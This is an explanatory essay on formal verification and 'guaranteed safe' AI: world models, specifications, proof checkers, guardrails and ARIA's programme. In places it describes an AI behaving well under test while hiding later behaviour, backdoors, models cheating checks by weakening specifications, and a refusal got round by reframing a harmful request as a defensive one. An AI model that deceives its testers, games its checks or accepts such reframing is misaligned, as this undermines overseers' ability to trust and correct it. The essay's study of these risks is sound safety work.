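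Any proof of this kind has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ", as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) puts it. False assumptions and incomplete specifications limit these proofs as much as they limit Russell's. If someone runs towards the robot at 3 metres per second, φ is false, the gap closes by 6.5 metres and the robot may hit them. ψ is incomplete because the robot can satisfy it while parked across a fire exit.

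The world model is separate from any picture of the world the AI system may have learned. Nora Ammann, another co-author, stressed this separation on The Cognitive Revolution, because the specification and the verifier both need something fixed to refer to. It also lets the people checking the robot inspect the model without interpreting a neural network.

How much the model must cover depends on the specification. In an online discussion of the paper, Joar Skalse wrote that the model only has to predict the variables that matter for safety, within the range of outputs the system may produce. Engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure without a theory of its users. Skalse thinks a specification such as "the AI will never copy itself to an external computer" might also need only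 a modest model. His critic replied that the variables that matter for safety may depend on almost everything else, in which case the model would have to be nearly as capable as the AI.

A model can leave out detail and still support a valid proof if it allows for everything that could really happen. The robot's model allows every walking speed from 0 to 1.5 metres per second instead of predicting how fast a particular person will walk, so it covers everything a walking person might do. Computer scientists call this a sound over-approximation, meaning a model that includes every real possibility and perhaps some impossible ones. Anything they prove about all the behaviours in the model also holds for the real ones. Theorists working on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a British government research programme, aim to define mathematical languages for over-approximating a wide range of settings.

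A more cautious model places tighter limits on the robot. If the model allowed people to run at 3 metres per second, the robot would have to slow down to about 1.8 metres per second to pass the check. If it allowed people to drop from the ceiling, the robot could not move at all.

### How strong each component can be

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component on a separate scale. The scale for world models has six levels:

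| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | No explicit model, only assumptions implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A simulator learned from data, whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test against models from the scientific literature |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models that someone has formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
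| 5 | No model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

The robot's four claims come closest to level 3, since an expert could check each one. Level 5 suits properties that don't depend on the system's surroundings, such as a sorting program always returning a sorted list, but most of the things people fear from AI do depend on the surroundings.

Specifications are rated on a scale from 0, meaning no specification, to 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. The robot's specification is far below 7 and doesn't need to reach it, because the robot does only one job. A general-purpose assistant would need a specification much higher on the scale, and someone would have to find out what people want before writing it. Assistance games are one possible way to do this.

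Verifiers range from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which is a formal proof. The lower levels are various kinds of testing. Above them are methods whose estimates approach the true probability of failure given enough computing time. Only the methods near the top give strong guarantees. They prove either that the specification always holds or that the chance of breaking it is below a stated figure, and these proofs cover every case the model allows, including those nobody thought to test.

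A high level on one scale can't make up for a low level on another. A level 10 proof about a level 1 simulator gives certainty about the simulator, but it applies to the world only as far as the simulator happens to be accurate. A regulator who asked for "formal verification" without specifying anything about the model could receive such a proof.

### Why testing is not enough

Companies mostly assess AI systems by trying them out. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that this can't provide the assurance people expect of other dangerous technologies. The simplest part of its argument is statistical.

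Suppose a regulator wants a self-driving car to have fewer than one serious failure per million miles, and the car drives a million miles without any. If its true rate were exactly one per million, the chance of a clean run would be e⁻¹, or about 37%. A car that just missed the standard would therefore pass this test more than a third of the time, and the clean run supports the claim at only about 63% confidence. In general, with a maximum failure rate λ and a desired confidence c, the distance the car must drive without a failure is

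−ln(1 − c) / λ.

For 95% confidence this comes to about three million miles. A single failure along the way would raise it to about 4.7 million.

A car company can afford to drive three million test miles, but testing becomes impractical when failures must be much rarer. Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone, at 95% confidence, would take three billion hours without a failure, which is 34 years for 10,000 copies running day and night. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who come from the tradition of safety-critical computing, likewise hold in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is insufficient for assurance.

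These figures hold only if the car meets the same mix of roads, weather and drivers after the test as during it, and its software doesn't change. If the company updates the software every month, strictly speaking it has to start counting again each time, unless it can show that the update doesn't affect safety.

Ammann gave two reasons why advanced AI is especially likely to break this assumption. First, a capable system might behave well during tests to hide how it will behave later, or it might contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that testers are unlikely to find. More tests of the same kind would reveal almost nothing about such a system. Second, a powerful system will change the world it works in, and so create situations that no test included.

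Ammann's example of a better approach is civil engineering. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s apparently collapsed within ten years, whereas engineers can now state that a given bridge, under a given load, has less than a one in a million chance of collapsing in the next ten. They got there by learning enough about loads and materials to calculate what would happen in cases they had not tried, rather than by driving more carts over bridges. The world model is supposed to make such calculations possible for AI. However, civil engineers also tested their theories on a great many bridges, some of which collapsed.

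### When the model is wrong

A certificate that is valid relative to a model may be worth very little if the model is often wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for this. Suppose that, at each step, the chance that the world departs from the model is at most ε, provided it hasn't done so already. The chance that the model holds for the first step is then at least 1 − ε, for the first two steps at least (1 − ε)², and so on. If the verifier has proved that a property holds for n steps in the model, it holds in the real world with probability at least

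(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The errors don't have to be independent of each other.

For the warehouse robot, a step could be one encounter with a person. If one encounter in a million falls outside the model, because somebody runs or there is oil on the floor, then ε = 10⁻⁶. Over 100,000 encounters, the probability that the robot never touches anyone while moving is at least 0.90. If the model is wrong once in 10,000 encounters, the same bound falls to 0.37 after 10,000 encounters. A fleet of 200 robots, each meeting 50 people a day, would have that many encounters in one day.

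These figures are minimums. The oil may be at the far end of the building, and the runner may be running away, so the robot could do much better than 0.37, but the proof guarantees only 0.37.

The bound extends to proofs that give a probability. If the verifier proves that the chance of harm within the model is at most δ, then the chance in the real world is at most

δ + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With δ at one in a million, ε = 10⁻⁶ and 100,000 steps, the total is about 9.5%, nearly all of it from error in the model. The certificate could truthfully state "one in a million" when the justified figure is about one in eleven, so readers need to know ε as well as δ.

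This is much harder for long-running agents. An agent that takes one step per second takes about 31.5 million steps in a year, so ε would have to be about three in ten billion to keep the bound at 99% for the whole year.

Someone also has to estimate ε, and the obvious way is by testing. Showing at 95% confidence that ε is below one in a million would take about three million encounters in which the model was never wrong, again under unchanged conditions. The proof therefore leaves a statistical problem, but a smaller one, because engineers can test a claim about floors or walking speeds in any warehouse, with any robot, and don't have to start again when the neural network changes.

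A model's test results may not carry over to every system. A planner that searches thousands of routes for the fastest one that passes the check will tend to pick routes where the model is too optimistic, so the model may be wrong more often about those routes than it was in the tests.

One way to reduce the damage is to give the robot a monitor that compares what happens with what the model allows and stops the robot if they disagree. If a gentle stop reveals that the floor is slippery, the monitor can then end the run before the robot collides with anything. This works for systems that have a safe state to fall back on, such as the robot, but not for an aircraft in mid-flight.

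The model could also improve during use. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model and build a symbolic version of it at the same time, so that a verifier can work on the symbolic version while the agent keeps learning. It cites research in which the error between the two can be measured, which would give part of ε. The rest of ε is the error between the predictive model and the world, which can be estimated only from experience of the world.

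### Tegmark and Omohundro: programs that carry proofs

The approaches in the family differ mainly in what they attach the proof to. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) attach it to the program. They build on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a machine-readable proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. The recipient checks the proof before running the program and doesn't need to trust the programmer.

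This works because a proof is usually much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anybody can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Similarly, a small, simple checker can confirm a proof that only a very capable AI could have found. Even a dishonest AI that tries to deceive the checker can't produce a valid proof of a false statement. This is an advantage over asking an AI to explain itself, because a more capable AI may simply be more persuasive.

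Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps:

1. discover the algorithms and knowledge the program needs
2. write the specification
3. write code that meets it
4. prove that the code meets it.

Machine learning already does the first step better than people for tasks such as translation, but it leaves the result inside a neural network that nobody can read. Tegmark and Omohundro think such networks are too messy to verify, so the finished program would generally not be a neural network. AI would either write ordinary code directly or use mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, to extract the algorithm from the network. They want people to stay in charge of the specification, with AI helping to make sure it is complete.

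In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro considered the third and fourth steps the hard ones. People had written an entire operating system kernel, seL4, with a proof of its properties, but it took enormous effort. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to take over this work, noting that the share of theorems AI could prove in one large library had risen from 56.5% in 2020 to 82.6% in 2022.

The same check can govern physical actions. Under a proposed "provable contract", secure hardware would act only after checking a proof of compliance. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would not run without a proof that the product was safe. Further contracts would set the rules for changing the first ones, such as who can vote on them. Whether such hardware could enforce a law is a separate question.

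Some of these examples are much harder than others. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to write a specification requiring that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and the world model for that proof consists mostly of facts about how the computer works. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, someone would need a model of human biology good enough to predict what the sequence does in the body. Skalse gives a similar example, saying that current tools can't prove a chemical safe to swallow because nobody has a detailed enough computational model of the body. Better theorem provers would help little, because the missing knowledge is about biology and proof-carrying code has no special way of supplying it.

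### Bengio: many theories and a cautious bound

Bengio's approach assumes that nobody will have a single reliable world model. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that has no goals in the world and takes no actions of its own. One part generates theories that could explain the available data. A second part answers questions by weighing those theories, and is meant to report how uncertain it is. Among other uses, the Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for a separate AI agent by estimating the probability that each proposed action will cause harm and blocking any that are too risky.

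The difficulty is that several theories may fit the data and disagree about the danger. Suppose there are three, which began with equal probabilities of a third. After seeing the data, the guardrail assigns them the probabilities below, and an agent then proposes an action:

| Theory | Probability after the data | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
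| C | 1% | 50% |

A system that used only the best theory would detect no danger. The average risk across all three theories is about 0.7%, which may look acceptable even though the action has a 50% chance of causing harm if theory C is true.

A cautious guardrail acts on the worst theory that is still plausible. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues derived bounds on harm by searching for theories that are both plausible and pessimistic. In a simple version of this idea, the guardrail discards a theory only when its probability falls below a small fraction d of its starting value. If the data come from one of the theories, the chance that the guardrail will ever discard the true one is at most d, because data produced by the true theory rarely make it look much less probable than it did at the start. As long as the true theory remains,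 the real chance of harm can't exceed the highest chance given by any remaining theory.

With d = 5%, the guardrail discards any theory that falls below 1.7%. That removes C, and the bound on harm is 2%. With d = 1%, the threshold is 0.33%, so C is kept and the bound is 50%. If the guardrail blocks any action with a bound above 5%, it allows this action at d = 5% but blocks it at d = 1%. Lowering d therefore makes the guarantee more reliable but blocks more actions, many of them harmless.

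Skalse argues that theories can disagree about details and still agree on what matters. Somebody who picks a building at random has less than a one in a million chance of guessing its floor plan, but can be almost sure that it has a door and a roof. A guardrail that blocks an action if any of its million plausible theories predicts disaster can therefore still allow actions that they all agree are safe. The theories are most likely to differ on new kinds of action, where the evidence is thin.

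The list of theories has to include the true one, like the prior in an assistance game, or the bound guarantees nothing. The mathematics also assumes exact probabilities, while a real Scientist AI would be a neural network that approximates them. Skalse notes that ordinary networks often make confident, wrong predictions in unfamiliar situations, and he sees the ability to keep track of several explanations as the main appeal of Bengio's plan. His critic doubts that it would do much better than an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are compared.

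### ARIA's gatekeeper, and what replaced it

The third variant uses proofs to decide which of a powerful AI's solutions can be used. ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, launched its programme based on the thesis in *Safeguarded AI*, by its programme director, Dalrymple (2024). In the original design, people and AI tools would write a world model and a specification for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. A capable AI would then look for a solution, together with a certificate that the solution meets the specification. Only solutions whose certificates passed the check would be used.

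The £59 million programme had three parts. The first would build the languages and software for world models, specifications and certificates. The second would develop the machine learning, and the third would apply the results. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 1 Programme Solicitation Call* (2025), which invited bids for the second part, still described the goal as a "gatekeeper", an AI designed to identify and reduce the safety risks of other AI agents.

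ARIA's design centres on the model of the surroundings more than Tegmark and Omohundro's does. Its certificates can also give probabilities, which suits an electricity grid, where demand and weather are uncertain. ARIA's gatekeeper would do most of its checking before a solution goes into use, while Bengio's guardrail would judge each action as it came up. People could inspect ARIA's model beforehand, but they might never have read the theories Bengio's guardrail would use.

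In an interview published in November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it had dropped the selection process for the machine learning part and was widening the first part. The tools, previously meant only for controlling physical systems, would also cover software and hardware verification, groups of AI agents whose work people can audit, and less formal kinds of knowledge. According to a later update on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the applications now focus mainly on cybersecurity.

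ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* now describes an open-source toolkit that "fleets of AI agents" would use to produce formally verified products quickly and in large numbers. This is close to Tegmark and Omohundro's third and fourth steps. The plan still includes theoretical work on which kinds of system people can model and which safety properties they can express.

The shift to cybersecurity makes modelling easier because people designed the computers and programs and can describe much of their behaviour exactly. For a proof about software, ε can be very small as long as the hardware works as its makers intended and attackers stay within the digital system. An electricity grid is also affected by storms, worn cables and customers' behaviour, so whoever certifies an AI to run one will still have to quantify how often the model is wrong about them.

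## How far do these guarantees reach in real systems?

Engineers have proved strong properties of real software, but mostly of small programs. They have also proved narrower properties of neural networks, typically networks far smaller than today's largest language models. Nobody has proved that a general-purpose AI system is safe, let alone beneficial. AI is now making proofs much easier to produce, which helps most where people can already state exactly what they want.

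### Verified software

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel controls which programs can use which parts of the computer, so a bug in it can undermine everything else. ARIA's May 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals puts the effort of verifying seL4 at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or one to two lines per person per working day. The original proof had about 200,000 lines, more than 20 for each line of the kernel. CompCert, a verified compiler for the C programming language, took six person-years and roughly 100,000 lines of proof.

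The seL4 proof shows that the kernel's C code behaves as specified in every case. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written assembly code were correct. These assumptions matter for security because correct source code can still compile into a vulnerable program. Extending the proof to the hardware is difficult. Chip makers typically describe a processor's instructions in hundreds of pages of prose, and ambiguities show up when two processors behave differently. Chip designers often prove smaller parts of a design correct and run random tests on the whole.

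The best evidence that such proofs help outside the laboratory comes from HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its engineers put verified components, including seL4, into real vehicles, one of them a manned helicopter. The components withstood sustained attack by professional hackers.

A proof about code covers only attacks on the code. It doesn't stop someone from tricking an employee into revealing a password, tampering with a supplier's product or exploiting a badly configured system. ARIA estimates that attacks on code alone account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. If that is right, 60–70% of the cost would remain even if all software were perfectly verified.

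### Verified neural networks

To verify a neural network, engineers must show that a property holds for every input in some range. Suppose a tiny network takes a number x between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. A second outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and an engineer wants to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5.

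Each of the two neurons outputs at most 1, so a crude bound on their sum is 2, and the proof fails. But the neurons are never active at the same time. If the verifier treats positive and negative x as separate cases, it finds that the sum is at most 1 in each, and the proof succeeds.

Each neuron of this kind can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid checking most of these by using crude bounds where those are good enough, but the work can still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

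One standard test problem is a set of 45 networks for a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network has 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers set during training. Its five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft. Researchers have proved that most of these networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. This guarantee is useful, but it depends on accurate sensor data about the other aircraft.

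Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Its problems have included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. For a classifier, the property usually verified is robustness, which means that no tiny change to the pixels of a given picture will change the label. A proof of robustness doesn't show that the original label was right, and each picture needs a separate proof.

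Companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading language models, but some openly released models have about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. It is also unclear what to prove about such models, so faster verifiers would not be enough. A small change to a photograph should not change its label, but a small change to a question, such as adding the word "not", often should change the answer.

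Another approach, proposed by Tegmark and Omohundro, is to extract an ordinary program from the network and verify that program instead. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a toy case. Researchers trained a network to add numbers, then used an automated tool that analysed it and wrote Python code that did the same thing. They then proved in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, that the program correctly adds any numbers, not just those in the training data. But addition has a short algorithm and an obvious specification, which most tasks people give language models lack.

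### How much AI lowers the cost of proof

AI can now do much of the work that took the seL4 team years, and a small checker can confirm the result. ARIA's call cites a 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, who tested what they call "vericoding". A language model receives a formal specification and has to write a program together with whatever the checker needs to confirm that the program meets it. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages, and off-the-shelf models succeeded at these rates:

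| Language | Specifications met |
|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% |
| Verus, a verifier for Rust programs | 44% |
| Lean, a language for mathematical proofs | 27% |

Part of the difference is probably because Dafny searches for much of the proof automatically, while Lean usually needs more of it spelled out. Models have improved since 2025, so the rates are likely higher now. But most such tasks are small and self-contained, and success on them doesn't show that a model could verify a whole operating system.

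AI is also writing far more code that needs checking. ARIA's second programme thesis mentions a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that might have taken a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The toolkit is longer than seL4, and the test did not require a proof that the toolkit was correct.

An AI-written proof goes wrong mainly by correctly proving the wrong statement. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order, so the checker will rightly accept the proof. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. People can easily spot this omission for sorting, but a similar one is harder to spot in a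 specification hundreds of lines long.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple pointed out that during training, it is harder for a model to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. That is true if the specification is fixed and correct. If the model also writes the specification, it can make the proof easier by writing a weaker one. ARIA therefore wants tools that help people check specifications for hidden assumptions and edge cases.

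Code translation largely avoids the problem, since the old program can serve as the specification. The new program must give the same output for every input. It will reproduce the old program's bugs, but people have usually worked around those for years and know many of them.

### What Safeguarded AI has funded and shown

ARIA's programme was the largest test of whether proofs could govern powerful AI in the physical world, but it has largely abandoned that test. At the start, ARIA funded 22 projects on the mathematics of world models, specifications and certificates. Nine more teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One application team, which studied pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of the chains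 and is now testing tools with industrial partners.

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit for the machine learning part, but it dropped that part and moved the money to its modelling and proof tools. Dalrymple told ARIA's interviewer that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later also dropped the second round of physical applications, though the existing projects could finish.

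ARIA gives two other reasons for the change. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to offer dangerous AI capabilities, by giving users only checked solutions and no direct access to the model. That made sense as long as companies might keep such models off the open market. On ARIA's programme page, the team says events have falsified this hypothesis. The second thesis adds that a timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers has become less likely.

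Neither reason implies that the method failed, but ARIA has not shown that it works for its intended use, such as an AI that runs an electricity grid under a certificate.

These guarantees are now being tested in cybersecurity, where ARIA is giving £22 million to eight projects. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Under the rules of the funding call, teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify a component for six weeks, an independent team attacks it for a week, and the builders spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The cycle includes attacks because a proof can't reveal an incomplete specification or a kind of attack that nobody thought to model.

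The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026, so the first attack reports would arrive in the second half of October at the earliest. ARIA's programme page lists no results from them yet. The programme ends in late 2027.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Many engineers doubt that proofs will ever cover much beyond software. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules for a prover to use. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, and that data is very hard to obtain. Dickson adds that engineers who build real systems have known about these limits for decades, and finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification dismiss them.

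The proposal to check DNA before synthesis shows how large the gap can be. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, says that proving a sequence harmless would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists do not know what a large share of human RNA does, and the proof might have to include quantum chemistry.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every way of assessing safety, including testing, relies on assumptions about the world. A proof at least states its assumptions. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

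This is a good reply to anyone who thinks testing avoids the problem, but it doesn't show that the assumptions in a world model are true, or that a model of the body or of society would be accurate enough to be useful. Even a rare mismatch between the model and reality can dominate the risk, as the error bound in the previous section showed.

In a comment on Dickson's post, Omohundro accepts most of the specific points but draws different conclusions from them. He agrees that formal methods are still uncommon and that this is some evidence that they face big obstacles. But he says that people will soon face much more powerful adversaries and that AI systems will become much better at mathematics. AI systems are already getting better at proofs about code. Better mathematics helps less with biology, where the missing knowledge has to come from experiments.

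The objection therefore matters least for narrow properties, such as a firewall dropping certain packets, which need only a modest model.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm is difficult to define mathematically. A specification such as "never take an action that causes a person to be harmed" needs definitions of harm and causation. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed both, but no proposal settles what should count as harm in every situation.

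The framework offers two ways around this problem. Developers can define harm for a particular use, as the warehouse robot's specification does. Or they can use several specifications, or a probability distribution over specifications, so that they rely less on any single one. ARIA suggests a specification that limits how likely a harmful outcome is compared with doing nothing. This resembles Russell's comparison between life with and without the machine, but someone still has to decide which outcomes are harmful.

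If a system must satisfy many specifications, and they are strict enough to rule out everything people might object to, it may be unable to do anything useful. If the developers leave some specifications out, the system can cause harm that those would have prevented. This trade-off is easier to manage for a narrow job. A robot that installs solar panels could be forbidden to injure animals or alter buildings irreversibly, and allowed to speak to people only from a fixed script. These rules would not cover everything that matters, but they would allow the robot to work.

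Conversation is much harder to specify because a good assistant has to influence people. It should be able to change a user's mind by pointing out a mistake, but not by flattery or deceit. The same sentence may inform one user and manipulate another, and nobody has a formal specification that reliably separates these cases. Until someone does, developers can prove things about what a chatbot has access to but very little about its effect on users.

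### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics argue that proofs of AI safety are impossible in principle. They often cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Under this theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

Suppose someone had a perfect checker for the property "never deletes the archive". For any program P, they could write a new program that first runs P in isolation, where P can't touch the archive, and then deletes the archive. The new program deletes the archive only if P eventually stops. The checker could therefore tell whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936, so no such checker can exist.

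This means no regulator can reach the right verdict on every program a company might submit. People can still prove a property of one particular program, as they did with seL4. A checker that answers either "proved" or "don't know" can also avoid ever approving an unsafe program, but it will sometimes fail to approve a safe one.

A regulator could therefore require developers to supply a proof and reject any system without one. Developers would then have a reason to build systems that are easy to verify, for example by limiting how many times each loop may run and sending every outside action through a small gate.

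The theorem also does not rule out a check that covers a fixed number of steps in a finite memory, because an algorithm could in principle try every case. A single pass through a neural network can be checked this way, but the check takes an enormous amount of computation, which better methods can reduce. Some questions about an agent that writes and runs its own programs without any limit cannot be decided, and Nayebi's result about altered agents, mentioned earlier, is one example.

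In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) makes the much broader claim that people cannot fully control advanced AI and can at best make it safer, not 100% safe. He considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and thinks that anything short of complete safety is inadequate when human survival is at stake. But he grants that verifying a program that plays tic-tac-toe is trivial.

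Advocates of guaranteed safe AI can accept that 100% safety is out of reach, because their framework allows a bound on the probability of harm. Whether any bound is low enough for a superintelligence depends on how much risk is acceptable, which impossibility theorems don't establish.

### A limit on advice that everyone can read

A more specific result concerns assistants that should help people with good intentions but not people with bad ones. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) begin *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* with a familiar trick. They told Claude Opus 5.5 that they wanted to upset a coworker and asked for strategies, and it refused. They then claimed that they expected a coworker to try to upset them and asked what to look out for. It gave them a list of tactics, which would be just as useful to someone who wanted to upset a coworker.

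To find out whether a cleverer answer could avoid this, they modelled the situation as a game between a defender and an attacker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Each side chooses an action without seeing the other's choice, and may choose at random with any probabilities. An AI with unlimited computing power gives advice that both can read.

Suppose a guard can watch either the front or the back door of a building. A burglary causes a loss of 3 through an unwatched front door, 1 through an unwatched back door, and nothing through a watched one. The guard does best by watching the front door at random three-quarters of the time, which gives an expected loss of 0.75 whichever door the burglar tries. If the AI announces this plan, the burglar can use it to work out his own best strategy. He needs to make the guard's two options equally bad. If he tries the front door with probability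 q, he needs 3q = 1 − q, which gives q = 1/4.

Anyone could solve this game without help. But in a large game, finding the best strategy from scratch is thought to require a long chain of calculations that extra processors can't shorten much. Mattsson and colleagues proved that, in almost all games of this type, a player who has the opponent's best strategy only has to solve a system of linear equations, and many processors can share that work.

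If the attacker can solve such equations, as well as any problem the defender can solve, then the AI cannot meet all of these requirements:

- It always tells the defender enough to find her best strategy.
- In at least one game, it does not tell the attacker enough to find his.
- It gives everyone the same advice, with everything needed to understand it.

The "harm" here falls only on guards who don't follow the advice, because a burglar who has read it can now be sure of an average gain of 0.75 against any guard. A guard who follows it still loses no more than 0.75 on average, even against that burglar. The result also concerns pure conflict between two sides, which describes few of the questions people ask a chatbot.

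Results are more mixed when the AI knows facts that the players lack. In another of the paper's games, a defender and an attacker each choose one of two places to search for treasure, and they split it if both choose the right one. The defender's expected share rises from 1/2 to 3/4 if the AI tells only her where the treasure is, but stays at 1/2 if it tells both players. Yet in some games the AI can help the defender by publishing certain facts and withholding others. When the game isn't one of pure conflict, a helpful AI can make the defender worse off. In one example, her payoff falls from 3 to 2 because the attacker knows that the AI will inform her and changes his plan.

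People who write specifications can use the theorem to decide which requirement to relax. Companies can vet users, as some already do for their most capable models, so that they don't have to give everyone the same advice. The assistant could also ask questions that only a defender is likely to answer well, though attackers may learn to fake the answers. Or the company can accept advice that is less than fully helpful, which its honest users will not like. If a developer doesn't know who is asking, no proof could support a promise to give full help to every defender and none to any attacker.

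### What developers can guarantee now

The guarantees available today vary widely with the type of use:

| Use | What a proof can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code | The new program gives the same results as the old one on every input | Bugs in the old program, faulty hardware |
| A small, security-critical program | The code always stays within its specification | Gaps in the specification, tricked employees, tampered supplies |
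| A small neural controller | A stated property holds over a whole range of inputs | Wrong sensor readings, properties nobody stated |
| An image classifier | Tiny changes to a given picture do not change its label | Whether the label is right, all other pictures |
| A robot with a speed limiter | It stops in time if the world model holds | How often the model is wrong |
| An agent behind an approval gate | No listed action runs without approval | Unlisted actions, careless approvals |
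| An open-ended assistant | Limits on what the surrounding software lets it reach | Whether its answers help or harm people |

The first two rows benefit most from AI-written proofs because the specification is available or people can write it with reasonable effort. Verifying large programs is still expensive.

One response to the last row would be to stop offering open-ended assistants and use AI only to produce verified tools. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports such tools but doubts that they could compete with generally capable AI. If that is right, companies will go on selling general assistants, and engineers can at best verify the software that contains them. They might prove that an assistant can reach the internet only through a monitored channel, whatever its neural network computes, but this would not show whether users should take the assistant's advice.

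## Whose benefit would be proved?

A proof that an AI system benefits people needs a rule for combining their interests, because most systems help some people and harm others. A navigation app that sends drivers down a quiet street saves them time but disturbs the residents' sleep. Whether people are better off overall depends on how much the drivers' time counts against the residents' sleep, which is a value judgement. The assistance game avoids this problem by including only one person.

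The strictest rule would require that an AI system leave nobody worse off. It avoids weighing one person against another, but few useful systems could pass it. A program that helps a firm find the best applicant is bad for whoever would otherwise have got the job.

It would be easier to prove only that a system benefits its owner, and companies have most reason to offer that proof. In *Norms for Beneficial A.I*, Fernandes, Santos and Lopes (2020) simulated a population of people playing random games against one another. People who adopt an AI system can use the true payoffs, while everyone else has a distorted version. The simulation assumes that the AI systems already know everybody's goals, so the only conflicts left are between people. Without regulation, purely selfish systems had the strongest advantage, even when a system that maximised the total payoff would have brought significant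 benefits to its user and to society. Some policies let adopters gain without harming others, but people took them up only under outside regulation. The payoffs are invented, so the simulation can't predict what real markets will do, but it illustrates how a machine could serve its owner perfectly and still harm everyone else.

### Adding up people's interests

The best-known argument for adding people's interests together comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who made it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It uses utilities, which are numbers chosen so that a person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. As Greaves sets it out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the theorem has three conditions:

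1. Each person's ranking of gambles obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The overall ranking, from better to worse for the group, obeys them too.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall ranking must be a ranking by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

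A similar result holds for machines. A policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another. If two people have the same beliefs about the world, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises the expected value of

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

for some weights w₁ and w₂. This is because the machine can choose at random between policies, so the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a shape with no dents. Every point on the outer edge of such a shape is the furthest point in some direction, and the weights give the direction.

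The theorem leaves the weights open, and they matter a great deal. Suppose a machine has to choose one of three plans for two people, and gives them equal weight:

| Plan | First person | Second person | Sum | Sum if the second person's scale is tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |

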